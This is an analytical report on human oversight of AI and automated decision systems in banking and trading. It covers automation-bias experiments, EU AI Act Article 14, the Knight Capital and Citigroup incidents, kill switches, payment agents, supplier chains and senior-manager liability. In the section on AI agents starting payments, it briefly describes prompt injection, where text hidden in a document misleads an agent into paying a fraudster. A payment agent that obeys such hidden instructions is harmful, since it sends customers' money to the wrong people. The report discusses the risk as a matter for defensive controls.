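*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed experiment on oversight and discrimination, which involved 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The bankers chose which of two applicants to lend to, twelve times. The applicants had earlier played a game in which they received money and decided how much to pay back. The bankers' pay depended on how much one of their chosen applicants had paid back.

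A third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third saw recommendations from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from an AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Those who decided without AI tended to favour women, while those with the discriminatory AI favoured men. With the fair AI, the gender gap disappeared but a nationality bias remained. Even when either AI graded one applicant clearly above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following the AI.

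A game with small payments can't show how often bankers would do this at work. In follow-up interviews, though, participants said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override. A bank that wants its reviewers to resist biased recommendations probably has to tell them so and check whether they do.

The bank could check by planting some recommendations that it knows to be wrong and counting how many its reviewers catch. It would also have to count how many correct recommendations they overturn, since reviewers who reject everything would catch every planted error.

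### Does requiring a human make a bad system acceptable?

Ben Green used evidence of this kind to criticize oversight rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Many such rules allow an agency to use a risky algorithm as long as a person supervises it. Green argued that people mostly can't do this job, so the rules create a false sense of security by making a flawed system look acceptable without fixing it. Green also argued that the rules let the agency and its supplier shift blame for errors to the person supervising the algorithm. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviewed and approved the plan.

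Green wrote about governments, but a bank could make the same mistake. It might accept a poorly tested credit model because an underwriter signs each refusal, and then blame the underwriter for signing.

In an experiment with one of Germany's largest savings banks, Yang and colleagues built an AI model that advised customers on investing in personal loans. In one version, a banker saw the AI's advice and had the final say. The bankers changed the advice but did not make it worse on average. Customers followed the advice more closely when they knew a banker had been involved, particularly for riskier investments. A further online experiment gave no sign that people expected better advice from a banker and AI together. They seemed to respond to the banker with emotional trust.

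The customers gained from this because the advice was good. A banker's name would presumably make bad advice more persuasive too, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the effect can work "for better or worse". This supports Green's claim that a human presence can make a system seem more credible than it is.

There are several replies to Green. *Better Together*, an article on fairness in the EU's AI Act, treats oversight as more than a way to catch biased outputs and counts accountability and empathy as part of fairness. An applicant may reasonably want a person to hear her explanation even if this doesn't change the bank's error rate. Wang and colleagues' loan experiment also shows that people can improve an accurate algorithm's decisions under the right conditions.

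Other researchers would keep the reviewer but not rely on the reviewer alone. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) take this view in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a longer report on their experiment for the European Commission. They recommend guidelines on when to override, a way for reviewers to justify their overrides, and regular checks on the results. They also recommend showing reviewers data on their own performance and biases.

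Green could accept most of these proposals, since he also wanted evidence that oversight works. The remaining disagreement is about what should happen when nobody has that evidence. Green's answer seems better for consequential decisions such as credit. The bank chooses the system, the staffing and the time per case, so it is much better placed than the applicant to test whether its reviewers catch mistakes.

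### What Article 14 will require

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system safely. The Act also requires the firm using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

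The Act treats AI as high-risk if it assesses individuals' creditworthiness or sets their credit scores, except when it is used to detect financial fraud. AI that assesses risk or sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance is also high-risk. The Act does not list car insurance, home insurance or lending to companies as high-risk uses.

These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published that July, postponed them. The new date for credit assessment systems is 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the same date for all stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used for access to essential services.

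Article 14 does not require a person to approve each loan. A lender could try to comply by reviewing exceptions or by monitoring, provided the oversight suits the risk. For the £8,000 loan, someone would need to be able to reverse the refusal, but the bank might still not assign anyone to review the file.

The article also requires developers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The experiment with Italian and German professionals gives some reason to doubt that awareness is enough, because an explicit warning about discrimination did not make participants follow the biased AI less than the fair one.

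According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), enforcement is also difficult because an authority can't prove that a reviewer relied too much on the machine without knowing what the right decision would have been. Oversight under Article 14 also has to protect fundamental rights, and people disagree about what counts as a fair result. The paper concludes that, for now, expert testimony may be the only workable way to prove automation bias.

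### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In trading, a reviewer may not have even 25 seconds. In two accidents, firms with full authority to stop their own orders took many minutes to do so. Both firms were using ordinary automation that followed fixed instructions, not machine learning.

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. In late July 2012 it installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held an old, unused function, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched that function on. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server began sending orders without keeping track of how many shares Knight had already bought or sold. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*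 (2013) describes what followed.

Starting at about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function by name. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that Knight used for unmatched trades. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen did not show the limit, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff also couldn't quickly tell where the positions were coming from.

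Knight had no written procedure for such an incident and no automatic halt for the faulty system, so its technology team tried to find the fault while the orders continued. In one attempt, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse.

Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then it had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second, and it lost over $460 million. In 2013 it paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the market access rule.

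Knight's staff could see that something was wrong and had the authority to disconnect the faulty system, but they did not know which one it was. Nobody had told them when it was acceptable to disconnect a system before finding the cause.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the value, which created a basket worth $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives an almost minute-by-minute account of the morning.

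| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 08:48 | The desk that normally monitored internal orders handed over to another desk because of staff leave |
| 08:54 | The trader began entering the basket |
| 08:56 | A pop-up listed 711 warnings, with only 18 visible without scrolling, and the trader overrode all those that could be overridden |
| 08:56:40 | Orders worth $189 billion began to reach the trading algorithm, and 284 alerts appeared on a monitoring screen within six seconds |
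| 09:07 | The trader noticed an unexpected position on a risk screen |
| 09:10:30 | After several attempts, the trader cancelled the remaining orders |
| 09:31 | A separate monitoring team emailed the covering desk |

The trader had checked the basket's size before sending it. But a data feed was down, so the software multiplied the 58 million units by −1 instead of by the price. The screen showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. The trader later clicked "OK" on a dialog box that showed the correct total for the orders still in the basket, about $196 billion.

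The covering desk usually watched orders from outside clients. As European share prices fell, its staff rang other trading desks and searched the news for the cause, without realising it was on their own monitoring screen. The separate monitoring team's system had filtered out all but eight of the 284 alerts. The team sent an email, got no answer, and followed up four hours later.

Automatic controls stopped far more than people did. They blocked, rejected or suspended orders worth about $418 billion, or 94% of the basket, without anyone having to read a warning. The trader cancelled the rest, but only after Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million. The staff responsible for monitoring stopped none of the orders. The trader took about ten minutes to notice the problem and three and a half minutes to cancel the orders, so an earlier warning that someone understood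 would have helped more than a faster way to cancel.

The FCA fined Citigroup's London business £27,766,200 in May 2024. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) imposed a further £33,880,000, for a total of about £61.6 million. The PRA's case was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024).

### Pre-trade limits and kill switches

A pre-trade limit is a check that software makes before an order leaves the firm. The software might reject any order that is worth more than a set amount or would take the firm's total position above a separate limit. The trader can't override a hard limit. A soft limit only produces a warning, and most of the 711 warnings in Citigroup's pop-up were of this kind.

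The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires American brokers to have controls that can stop erroneous orders and orders above preset credit or capital thresholds. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. If these built up evenly over 45 minutes, they grew by roughly $2.5 million a second, and an automatic block at the firm's $2 million limit would have taken effect within the first second.

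A limit has to be set at the right level to be effective. Citigroup had a hard limit of $2 billion for each share in a basket, which the FCA found too high to be effective. Citigroup also had a control that suspended trading in a share after its price moved by 5%. It raised this threshold to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed the new threshold until after the accident.

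The most important missing control was a hard limit on the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and the FCA concluded that it would have stopped every order in London. Within two weeks of the accident, Citigroup had added a $4 billion limit in London. That is still about 69 times what the trader meant to sell, so a basket ten times too large would pass this check. A much lower limit would also block legitimate trades, and traders would soon ask for exceptions.

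A kill switch stops a system that is already running, usually by blocking new orders and cancelling those still waiting. It can't undo completed trades, and it works only if a person or an automatic trigger detects the problem. A firm can avoid part of Knight Capital's difficulty by deciding in advance who may use the switch and at what level of loss, and by allowing them to use it before they find the cause.

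Shutting down an AI system can also cause harm. *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) records a February discussion among experts in a group co-chaired by the Bank of England and the FCA. Some members worried that using a kill switch on a faulty system could also hold up payments across the financial system. Members also expected AI agents to act so quickly that existing kill switches and escalation procedures might be too slow. For some higher-risk uses, they suggested circuit breakers, defined by the firm in advance, that would trip without a person having to notice a problem first.

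### When an AI agent starts a payment

A bank can put pre-trade limits on an AI agent's payments, but limits on each agent may not be enough. Suppose 10,000 customers have agents that can each pay out up to £500 at a time and £2,000 a day. A faulty update to the agents' shared model could send £20 million to the wrong places in a day without any agent breaking its limits. The bank would also need a limit on the agents' combined payments, much as Knight needed one for the whole firm.

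The errors may also be harder to recognise. Knight's orders were extraordinary in number and Citigroup's in size, but an agent misled by a fraudster may make a single £400 payment, on time and from the right account, to the wrong person. Steptoe points to prompt injection, in which someone manipulates the agent's instructions, for example through text hidden in a document the agent reads. A limit on the amount would not catch such a small payment, but a rule about recipients might. The bank could let the agent pay anyone the customer has paid before, and hold payments to new recipients until a person approves them.

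Holding more payments leaves reviewers less time for each one. If agents start 10,000 payments a day and the bank holds 1% of them, its ten reviewers can spend about 42 minutes on each. If it holds every payment, they are back to 25 seconds. The bank could ask customers to approve payments instead, but customers who use an agent to save time may approve whatever it proposes.

The FCA has told firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an AI agent, according to The Paypers. Firms that accept them should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent is allowed to do. The FCA also expects them to understand the controls needed to manage the risks in real time. A bank that can't tell an agent from the customer would struggle to set a separate limit for the agent, or to switch it off without locking the customer out.

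Stopping an agent partway through a task can leave the customer worse off. For instance, the agent may have moved money out of the account that pays the mortgage but not yet replaced it. Steptoe suggests that effective oversight may require the ability to restrict an agent's permissions as well as to suspend it. A bank that suspects fraud could then stop the agent from paying new recipients but let it finish the transfer that covers the mortgage.

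## Who controls the decision when the AI comes from a supplier?

A bank can restrict an AI agent's permissions at once if its own engineers run the agent, but it may have to send a request and wait if a supplier does. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that third-party systems made up 39% of all AI systems in the 2026 British survey, up from 17% in 2022. For the most important third-party systems, four in five firms relied on the supplier's assurances and the contract.

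The supplier often has suppliers of its own. A software vendor may send each request to a large model that another company developed, and that company may rent its computers from a cloud provider. Each company can see and change a different part of the system, and a financial supervisor may have the right to examine only some of the companies.

### From the bank to the data centre

Suppose the bank that refused the £8,000 loan buys software that a vendor wrote to read applicants' bank statements. The software uses a language model from an AI developer to label each payment into an account as wages, benefits, a gift and so on. It then gives the bank a figure for monthly income, which the bank's own credit model uses.

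| Company | What it can inspect | What it can change | What British financial supervisors can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Applicants' statements, the system's outputs and whatever the vendor discloses | Its credit model and cut-offs, and whether to use the system at all | Everything the bank holds |
| Software vendor | Its own code, its instructions to the language model and the model's answers | The code, the instructions and the choice of model | Mainly what the bank's contract opens to them |
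| Model developer | The model, its training data and its test results | The model, and how long each version stays available | Little directly, unless the Treasury designates the developer as critical |
| Cloud provider | Its own machines and network | Computing capacity and where the work runs | The resilience of critical services, if the Treasury has designated the provider |

The bank can check the income figure against the statement and correct it, but neither the bank nor the vendor can find out why the model misclassified a payment as a gift. The developer has the best chance of finding out but has no reason to look into one applicant's payments.

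The developer can also change the model. In February 2026, members of the AI Consortium noted that firms could know little about a model's design, changes in its performance or its update schedule, and that vendors often introduced changes at short notice. At a workshop in June, members added that most uses of generative AI combine several models and components, and that suppliers can update models independently. They therefore wanted firms to test both the individual parts and the whole system.

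For example, the bank's validators might approve the statement reader in January. In May, the developer replaces the language model with one that is more accurate on average but tends to treat irregular payments from individuals as gifts. A childminder whose clients pay her by bank transfer now appears to earn £1,100 a month instead of £1,900, and the bank refuses her a loan. Nobody at the bank has changed anything, and its inventory still lists the reader as validated in January.

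The bank could catch this without any access to the model. It could keep a set of old statements, run them again after each update and compare the labels. Staff don't need to know which label is right to notice that one has changed. If an update affects one applicant in 200, a set of 500 statements has a

1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 92%

chance of including at least one affected case. If it affects one in 1,000, the chance falls to 39%. A language model may also label the same payment differently from one run to the next, so the bank would have to repeat the test to separate an update from ordinary variation.

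A bank that waits for notice of an update may have too little time to run the test, or may never get the notice. Running the same statements every night would avoid this. It would be a form of ongoing monitoring, which many firms in the British survey did not report.

Developers commonly let customers stay on a fixed version of a model for a while, but they eventually retire it. Staying on an old version can also be unsafe. Denis Beau, first deputy governor of the Bank of France, suggested in December 2026 that regulators might consider deadlines for installing security updates, because AI finds new software weaknesses so quickly, according to Таралеж's Bulgarian news report *Доставчици на изкуствен интелект може да попаднат под финансов надзор в ЕС*. The security team may want an update installed the same night, even though a validator would like weeks to test it.

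### What a contract can secure

Firms try to make up for their lack of access by writing rights into contracts. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires them to do this. The act has applied since January 2025 and governs how financial firms manage their technology risks. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* (2026) lists what firms' contracts with technology suppliers must cover, including audits and inspections, incident reports, subcontractors, cooperation with regulators and the right to terminate. The terms must be stricter if the service supports a critical or important function.

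American banks have more freedom over contract terms. Mayer Brown advises them to write the limits on an agent's actions into the contract and to require a formal change process for any expansion of the agent's access or autonomy. It also recommends that the vendor report actions outside the agreed limits, even those too minor to entitle the bank to a remedy.

These terms are useful, especially the duty to report, but the bank's contract is usually with the vendor rather than the model's developer. The contract may let the bank's auditors inspect the vendor's records, but it gives them no right to inspect the developer's model unless the vendor has obtained that right and passed it on. A small vendor is unlikely to get special terms from a large AI company. Even with access, the auditors would be inspecting a model that its own developer can only partly explain.

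A warranty that the system is accurate also doesn't give the bank control over any particular decision. If the vendor breaches the warranty, the bank may get compensation, but that doesn't get the childminder her loan.

Firms seem aware of the difficulty. Wraight reports that 54% of respondents to the 2026 survey chose applying model risk management to vendors' models as a governance problem, and 49% chose overseeing systems that third parties supplied or strongly influenced. Participants in the Bank of England's roundtables in late 2025 said negotiations with AI suppliers were slow.

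Small lenders still have reasons to rely on suppliers. A specialist that serves 500 lenders can afford more testing than any small lender could, and one thorough independent audit could serve all 500. In October 2025, the AI Consortium identified a need for third-party assurance and minimum standards. Such standards would help a small lender more than another audit clause it has no staff to use. The lender would still have to check how the system performs on its own customers, who may differ from other lenders' customers.

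### Could the bank leave?

The right to terminate can put more pressure on a supplier than any other contract term, but only if the bank has an alternative. According to Lewis Silkin, many firms described their cloud relationships as highly critical and difficult to replace, but only a minority had tested their exit plans. The Australian firm with the "black box" credit model had to keep it for months because it had no replacement.

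The bank could test its exit plan for the statement reader by sending a few hundred real applications through a rival system, comparing the results and timing the switch. Validators would have to approve the replacement. The credit model might also need a new cut-off, because it was trained on income figures from the old system.

A new vendor may use the same developer as the old one. In the British survey, the top three providers accounted for 79% of the relationships firms reported for cloud and computing services, and 54% of those for direct access to AI models. If the top three had equal shares, a failure at one of them would affect about 26% of the cloud relationships or 18% of the model relationships, though the share of decisions affected could differ. The model figure may understate the concentration, because a bank that buys from a vendor may not report, or even know, whose model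 the vendor uses.

In December 2026, a report by the Bank of England's AI experts warned that firms would probably adopt AI faster than suppliers became replaceable, according to *Bank of England*, a German news summary by HeadTopics. The experts included Amazon and Microsoft staff, who had no obvious interest in exaggerating the problem.

### When the supplier's score is the decision

If a bank almost always follows a supplier's output, it may be more accurate to say the supplier made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union took this view in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells lenders scores estimating how likely people are to repay.

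A bank refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

The Court rejected that argument on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The Court held that SCHUFA makes such a decision when it calculates a score, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to offer a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

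The Court gave "decision" a broad meaning mainly so that the applicant could get an explanation from a company able to give one. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the bank would have to explain a calculation it had never seen, while SCHUFA, which knew how the calculation worked, would not. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the bank had formal authority over the loan, SCHUFA had much of the real authority, and the Court placed the duties of a decision-maker on SCHUFA.

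Article 22 therefore allows SCHUFA to make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, there must be safeguards. For decisions based on a contract or consent, these include the right to obtain human intervention and to contest the decision.

Someone at SCHUFA who reviews a score can correct it but can't grant the loan, so the applicant would have to take the corrected score back to the bank. The ruling also gives banking supervisors no new power to inspect SCHUFA, because data protection authorities enforce the GDPR.

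The Court did not say how much reliance counts as drawing "strongly" on a score. A lender that combines a score with its own data and often departs from it may still be the decision-maker. In the £8,000 loan example, the credit bureau supplied a false record, but it would probably not count as the decision-maker, even if the ruling bound British courts, because the bank's own model produced the 7.2%. The vendor of the statement reader resembles SCHUFA even less, because it supplies an income figure and probably handles the data on the bank's instructions, whereas SCHUFA calculated its scores on its own account.

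### Which suppliers can a supervisor examine?

Banking supervisors have their own powers over some suppliers, which don't depend on a bank's contract.

| Power | Suppliers it covers | Specialist AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| UK critical third parties regime | Those the Treasury designates, nine by November 2026 | None |
| EU's DORA | Those the European authorities designate, 19 in 2025 | None |
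| US Bank Service Company Act | Companies that perform certain services for banks, without any designation | Possibly, depending on the service |
| US credit union supervision | None without the supplier's consent | None without their consent |

Britain took several years to use its powers. In 2021, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded that reliance on a few cloud and other providers could increase risks to financial stability without more direct oversight, according to HM Treasury (2024). Parliament passed the law allowing such oversight in 2023, and the regulators' rules took effect in January 2025. The Treasury made its first designations in July 2026, after Parliament's Treasury Committee had criticised the slow pace. They covered subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

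Five more suppliers followed on 17 November: BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Most are best known for financial data, investment software or payments.

The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA can gather information from these suppliers, assess their resilience, and make and enforce rules for them. But these powers cover only the services that matter to the financial system as a whole, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. The Treasury also designates specific legal entities, as Mondaq's *HM Treasury Makes First Designations Under UK CTP Regime* (2026) explains. For example, it designated Google Cloud EMEA Limited, not the part of Google that develops AI models.

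Breeden told the Treasury Committee in April 2026 that the Treasury could designate an AI provider if a failure or disruption of its services would threaten financial stability. A vendor whose faulty system caused six small lenders to refuse thousands of creditworthy people would probably not meet that test, because the system might never go offline and the lenders might be too small for their mistakes to threaten financial stability.

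DORA has a similar purpose. In November 2025, the EU's three financial authorities designated 19 technology suppliers as critical. National Technology's *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* names IBM, Orange and the London Stock Exchange Group among them. The authorities can demand information, inspect a supplier and recommend changes. They can't order the supplier to follow a recommendation, but national supervisors can, as a last resort, require financial firms to temporarily stop using the service. The threat of a suspension could put strong pressure on a supplier, but a suspension would also disrupt the banks that the authorities want to protect.

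No specialist AI developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, was on the EU's list of designated suppliers in December 2026. UA.News' *EU may extend financial oversight to AI companies* reports that the director of joint oversight under DORA expects such companies to meet the criteria in future. An official at the Central Bank of Ireland said the first designation was only a matter of time. The position is less clear for cloud suppliers that also offer AI models. Google develops its own, and Amazon sells access to Anthropic's through its cloud, so a European bank may already be using an undesignated developer's model through a designated supplier.

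In the United States, the Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets federal banking agencies examine certain services that a bank hires another company to perform, as though the bank were doing the work on its own premises. This authority doesn't depend on a list of suppliers. In practice, the agencies choose which suppliers to examine and concentrate on those that matter most to banks. Banks must notify their supervisor when they outsource these services.

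The Act covers clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical and similar functions. A vendor that calculates credit scores for a bank seems to perform a statistical function. A company that offers a general-purpose language model is harder to classify, because the bank may use the model both to estimate incomes and to draft letters. The Act does not cover insurers or trading firms.

The National Credit Union Administration, which supervises American credit unions (lenders owned by their customers), has no equivalent power. It had one around 2000, when people feared that computers would fail at the change of date, but the power expired at the end of 2001. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended in 2015 that Congress grant such a power, and repeated the recommendation in a May 2025 report on AI in financial services. Many credit unions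 are small and buy their AI from suppliers, so when their supervisor asks them for documents, they may not have them, and the supplier need not provide them.

### Working systems with wrong answers

The British and European powers mainly cover whether a supplier's service keeps running, with good reason. Financial firms in the EU reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, and suppliers caused about 29% of them, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA* (2026). In Britain, third-party problems made up 27% of incidents reported to the FCA, according to Mondaq's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026). In late 2026, a Google Cloud outage disrupted financial companies in Europe for several hours, and a Microsoft outage lasted 24 hours.

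An outage is easy to notice, though. The new version of the statement reader could misjudge childminders' incomes all year without going offline, and nobody at the developer, the vendor or the bank would have an incident to report. According to Legal 500, the FCA plans to apply its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses, which would help with errors that a firm has discovered.

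A supervisor may be better placed than any bank to discover some problems with a supplier's model. Suppose 20 banks use the same model, and each decides 1,000 applications from self-employed people a month and normally refuses 20%. Chance alone typically moves one bank's monthly refusal rate by about 1.3 percentage points, so a rise of one point wouldn't stand out. If the rate rose by one point at all 20 banks, a supervisor who combined their figures would find the rise hard to attribute to chance, which typically moves the combined rate by only about 0.3 points.

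In June, members of the AI Consortium similarly noted that correlated errors could spread gradually and might become apparent only by comparing firms. Supervisors could compare firms using information they can already demand from banks, without inspecting the AI developer. They would need to know which banks use which model, and the banks would have to record their decisions in a comparable way. Even then, the comparison would show that something had changed, but not whether the new model or a weaker economy was responsible. Comparing lenders that use the model with those that don't would help separate the two causes.

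The FCA still holds the bank responsible for what a vendor's system does, as Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) explains. That responsibility gives the bank a strong reason to choose its suppliers carefully, but no way to see the model or stop the developer from changing it.

### An order from outside financial supervision

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic announced that the US government had told it to block foreign users from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Commerce Department cited national security. Anthropic couldn't block only foreign users, so it withdrew the models from everyone, according to Fakti.bg's *UK Urgently Assesses Economic Impact of Potential Loss of Access*, which retells a Financial Times story. Lawfare reported in October that the models were available again on 1 July.

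The Commerce Department does not supervise banks, and it used export controls, which banking supervisors can't overrule. A British bank with a sound contract, a recent validation and the PRA's full approval could still have lost access to either model because of a decision in Washington that had nothing to do with the bank.

Accounts of the withdrawal don't say whether any bank, insurer or trading firm had to stop using a system. The order covered only two models, so a firm that used an older one could have kept using it. But the British government was worried about losing access in future and ordered an urgent assessment of the economic damage that would cause. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, was somewhat encouraged that Anthropic had been unable to cut off foreigners alone, since a government may hesitate to deprive its own companies of a model.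 He also warned that Washington could use access to AI as leverage.

According to Wraight, the trade body techUK argues that British finance doesn't need to own its technology as long as it has capability, control and choice. Most banks couldn't build a leading AI model, but a choice of suppliers protects them only if they can switch before losing a model does much harm. The two Anthropic models were unavailable for 19 days, so a bank that needed three months to validate a replacement would have had the original back long before it finished.

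## Can directors and senior managers be held responsible for decisions they did not make?

Britain's FCA holds a bank responsible for its vendors' systems and can also pursue the executive in charge. The head of consumer lending in the £8,000 loan example never saw the refusal and could not have known about the phone company's mistake. The FCA could still investigate that executive personally if the bank's refusals broke the rules. It would have to show that the executive's own conduct fell short, which is difficult when software made the decision.

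### What "reasonable steps" means

Parliament created the senior managers regime after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators had struggled to hold individual bankers responsible for failures because so many committees had shared the decisions. The regime took effect for banks in 2016 and later expanded to insurers and most other financial firms. A firm needs the regulators' approval before it appoints someone to a senior role such as chief executive or chief risk officer. Each of these managers has a written statement of responsibilities, and the firm keeps a map of how the statements fit together.

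A name on the map does not make its owner liable for everything that goes wrong. To act under what lawyers call the duty of responsibility, a regulator must show that:

- the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
- the manager was responsible for that part of the business at the time;
- the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to stop the breach from happening or continuing.

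Parliament had first planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but it dropped the idea before it took effect.

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes a second way to hold senior managers responsible, under the regulators' conduct rules. These require a senior manager to take reasonable steps to control the business effectively and ensure it complies with regulation. Before taking action against a manager, the FCA considers "personal culpability", meaning whether the manager acted deliberately or fell below a reasonable standard in the circumstances.

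No senior role exists specifically for AI, and the FCA and PRA told Parliament's Treasury Committee that they saw no need for one. The chief operating officer usually runs the technology, the chief risk officer oversees the controls, and the head of lending is responsible for how the bank treats applicants. Addleshaw Goddard doubts that the head of lending could avoid responsibility by blaming the other two. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 72% of firms said their executive leadership was accountable for AI uses, but most firms named three or more accountable people or bodies. The regulator therefore has several people to question, but each has a reason to assume that another was monitoring the AI.

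### A credit model that drifts

Suppose the head of consumer lending approves the credit model in January, after independent validators have passed it. In the spring, phone companies begin reporting late bills sooner, so people who pay a few days late now appear to have missed a payment. The model has not changed, but it now overstates the risk of lending to them.

| Estimated risk of default | What the bank does | Share of applicants in January | Share in June |
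|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Lends | 60% | 50% |
| 5% to 7% | Refers to an underwriter | 15% | 15% |
| Above 7% | Refuses | 25% | 35% |

Lenders often watch for this with a figure called the population stability index. If *e*ᵢ is the share of applicants in band *i* at approval and *a*ᵢ is the share now, the index is

PSI = Σ (*a*ᵢ − *e*ᵢ) × ln(*a*ᵢ / *e*ᵢ).

The middle band has not moved and adds nothing. The other two give

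(0.50 − 0.60) × ln(0.50 / 0.60) + (0.35 − 0.25) × ln(0.35 / 0.25) ≈ 0.018 + 0.034 = 0.052.

A common rule of thumb treats anything below 0.1 as stable, so the monthly report shows green while the bank refuses 40% more people than it did in January. (Splitting the scores into more bands could give a higher figure.)

The January approval is hard to fault, since the executive had an independent validation and a plan for monitoring. June is less clear. Relying on an index that many lenders use is a respectable defence, and under its guidance on the duty, the FCA should not judge managers with hindsight. But the index measures how far the scores have moved, not whether the refusals are right. Anyone running a lending business would also notice that it was making fewer loans, and might be expected to ask why.

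In September, the complaints team warns the executive that the bank is refusing people who had paid their phone bills. The executive asks for a review by the end of the year and leaves the model running. If the bank gets 10,000 applications a month and half of the extra refusals are wrong, it wrongly refuses another 1,500 people before the review is finished in December. The executive is most likely to be held responsible at this stage, because they had been warned and could have sent those cases to underwriters the next morning. The duty covers continuing breaches, so a manager who reasonably approved a system can still fail in that duty by acting too slowly.

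The FCA would still need to establish that the bank broke a rule. The obvious candidate is the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid causing customers foreseeable harm. The harm was certainly foreseeable by late September.

Addleshaw Goddard gives a harder example. A manager approves a tool that tested well, despite advice that it will sometimes fail in ways nobody can yet prevent. The tool cuts the average wait for a decision from a month to two days. Results are the same as before for 95% of customers, but the tool fails badly for the other 5% and causes serious harm. Addleshaw Goddard sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable, but considers the question arguable under the current rules.

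With 10,000 customers, that would mean 9,500 quicker decisions and 500 people seriously harmed. The manager's approval might well have been reasonable if they had arranged for staff to identify those 500 quickly and put things right. It would be much harder to defend if the manager knew that some customers would suffer and had no way of finding out which.

### From "wait and see" to 20 case studies

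The argument over how much the authorities should spell out lasted through most of 2026. At an October 2025 hearing, recorded in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), the FCA maintained that individuals at firms were already "on the hook" for harm from AI. The industry was less confident. It told the Committee that some senior managers struggled to assess the risks of opaque tools, and that the regime expected them to control systems they could not explain. The Committee also heard that uncertainty about personal liability might be discouraging firms from using AI.

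The Treasury Committee made the "wait and see" charge in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January. It also asked for AI-specific stress tests and, by the end of the year, practical guidance on consumer protection and on how much assurance senior managers should have before they rely on an AI system.

In replies published in April, the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA all rejected the “wait and see” label and argued that existing rules already cover AI (Wiles, 2026, *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism*). In the Bank's letter, Breeden pointed to the PRA's 2023 model risk principles, which deliberately included factors relevant to AI, and to the PRA's decision to make AI a supervisory priority for 2026. According to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow, the FCA cited a 2024 document on how the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime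 apply to AI.

| What the Committee wanted | What it had by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Stress tests specific to AI | The Bank was analysing AI scenarios to inform its wider stress tests, and adding them to cyber and operational tests |
| Guidance on consumer protection | Examples of good and poor practice from the FCA, with no new requirements |
| Guidance on the assurance expected of senior managers | The same examples, and a later FCA statement on AI agents |
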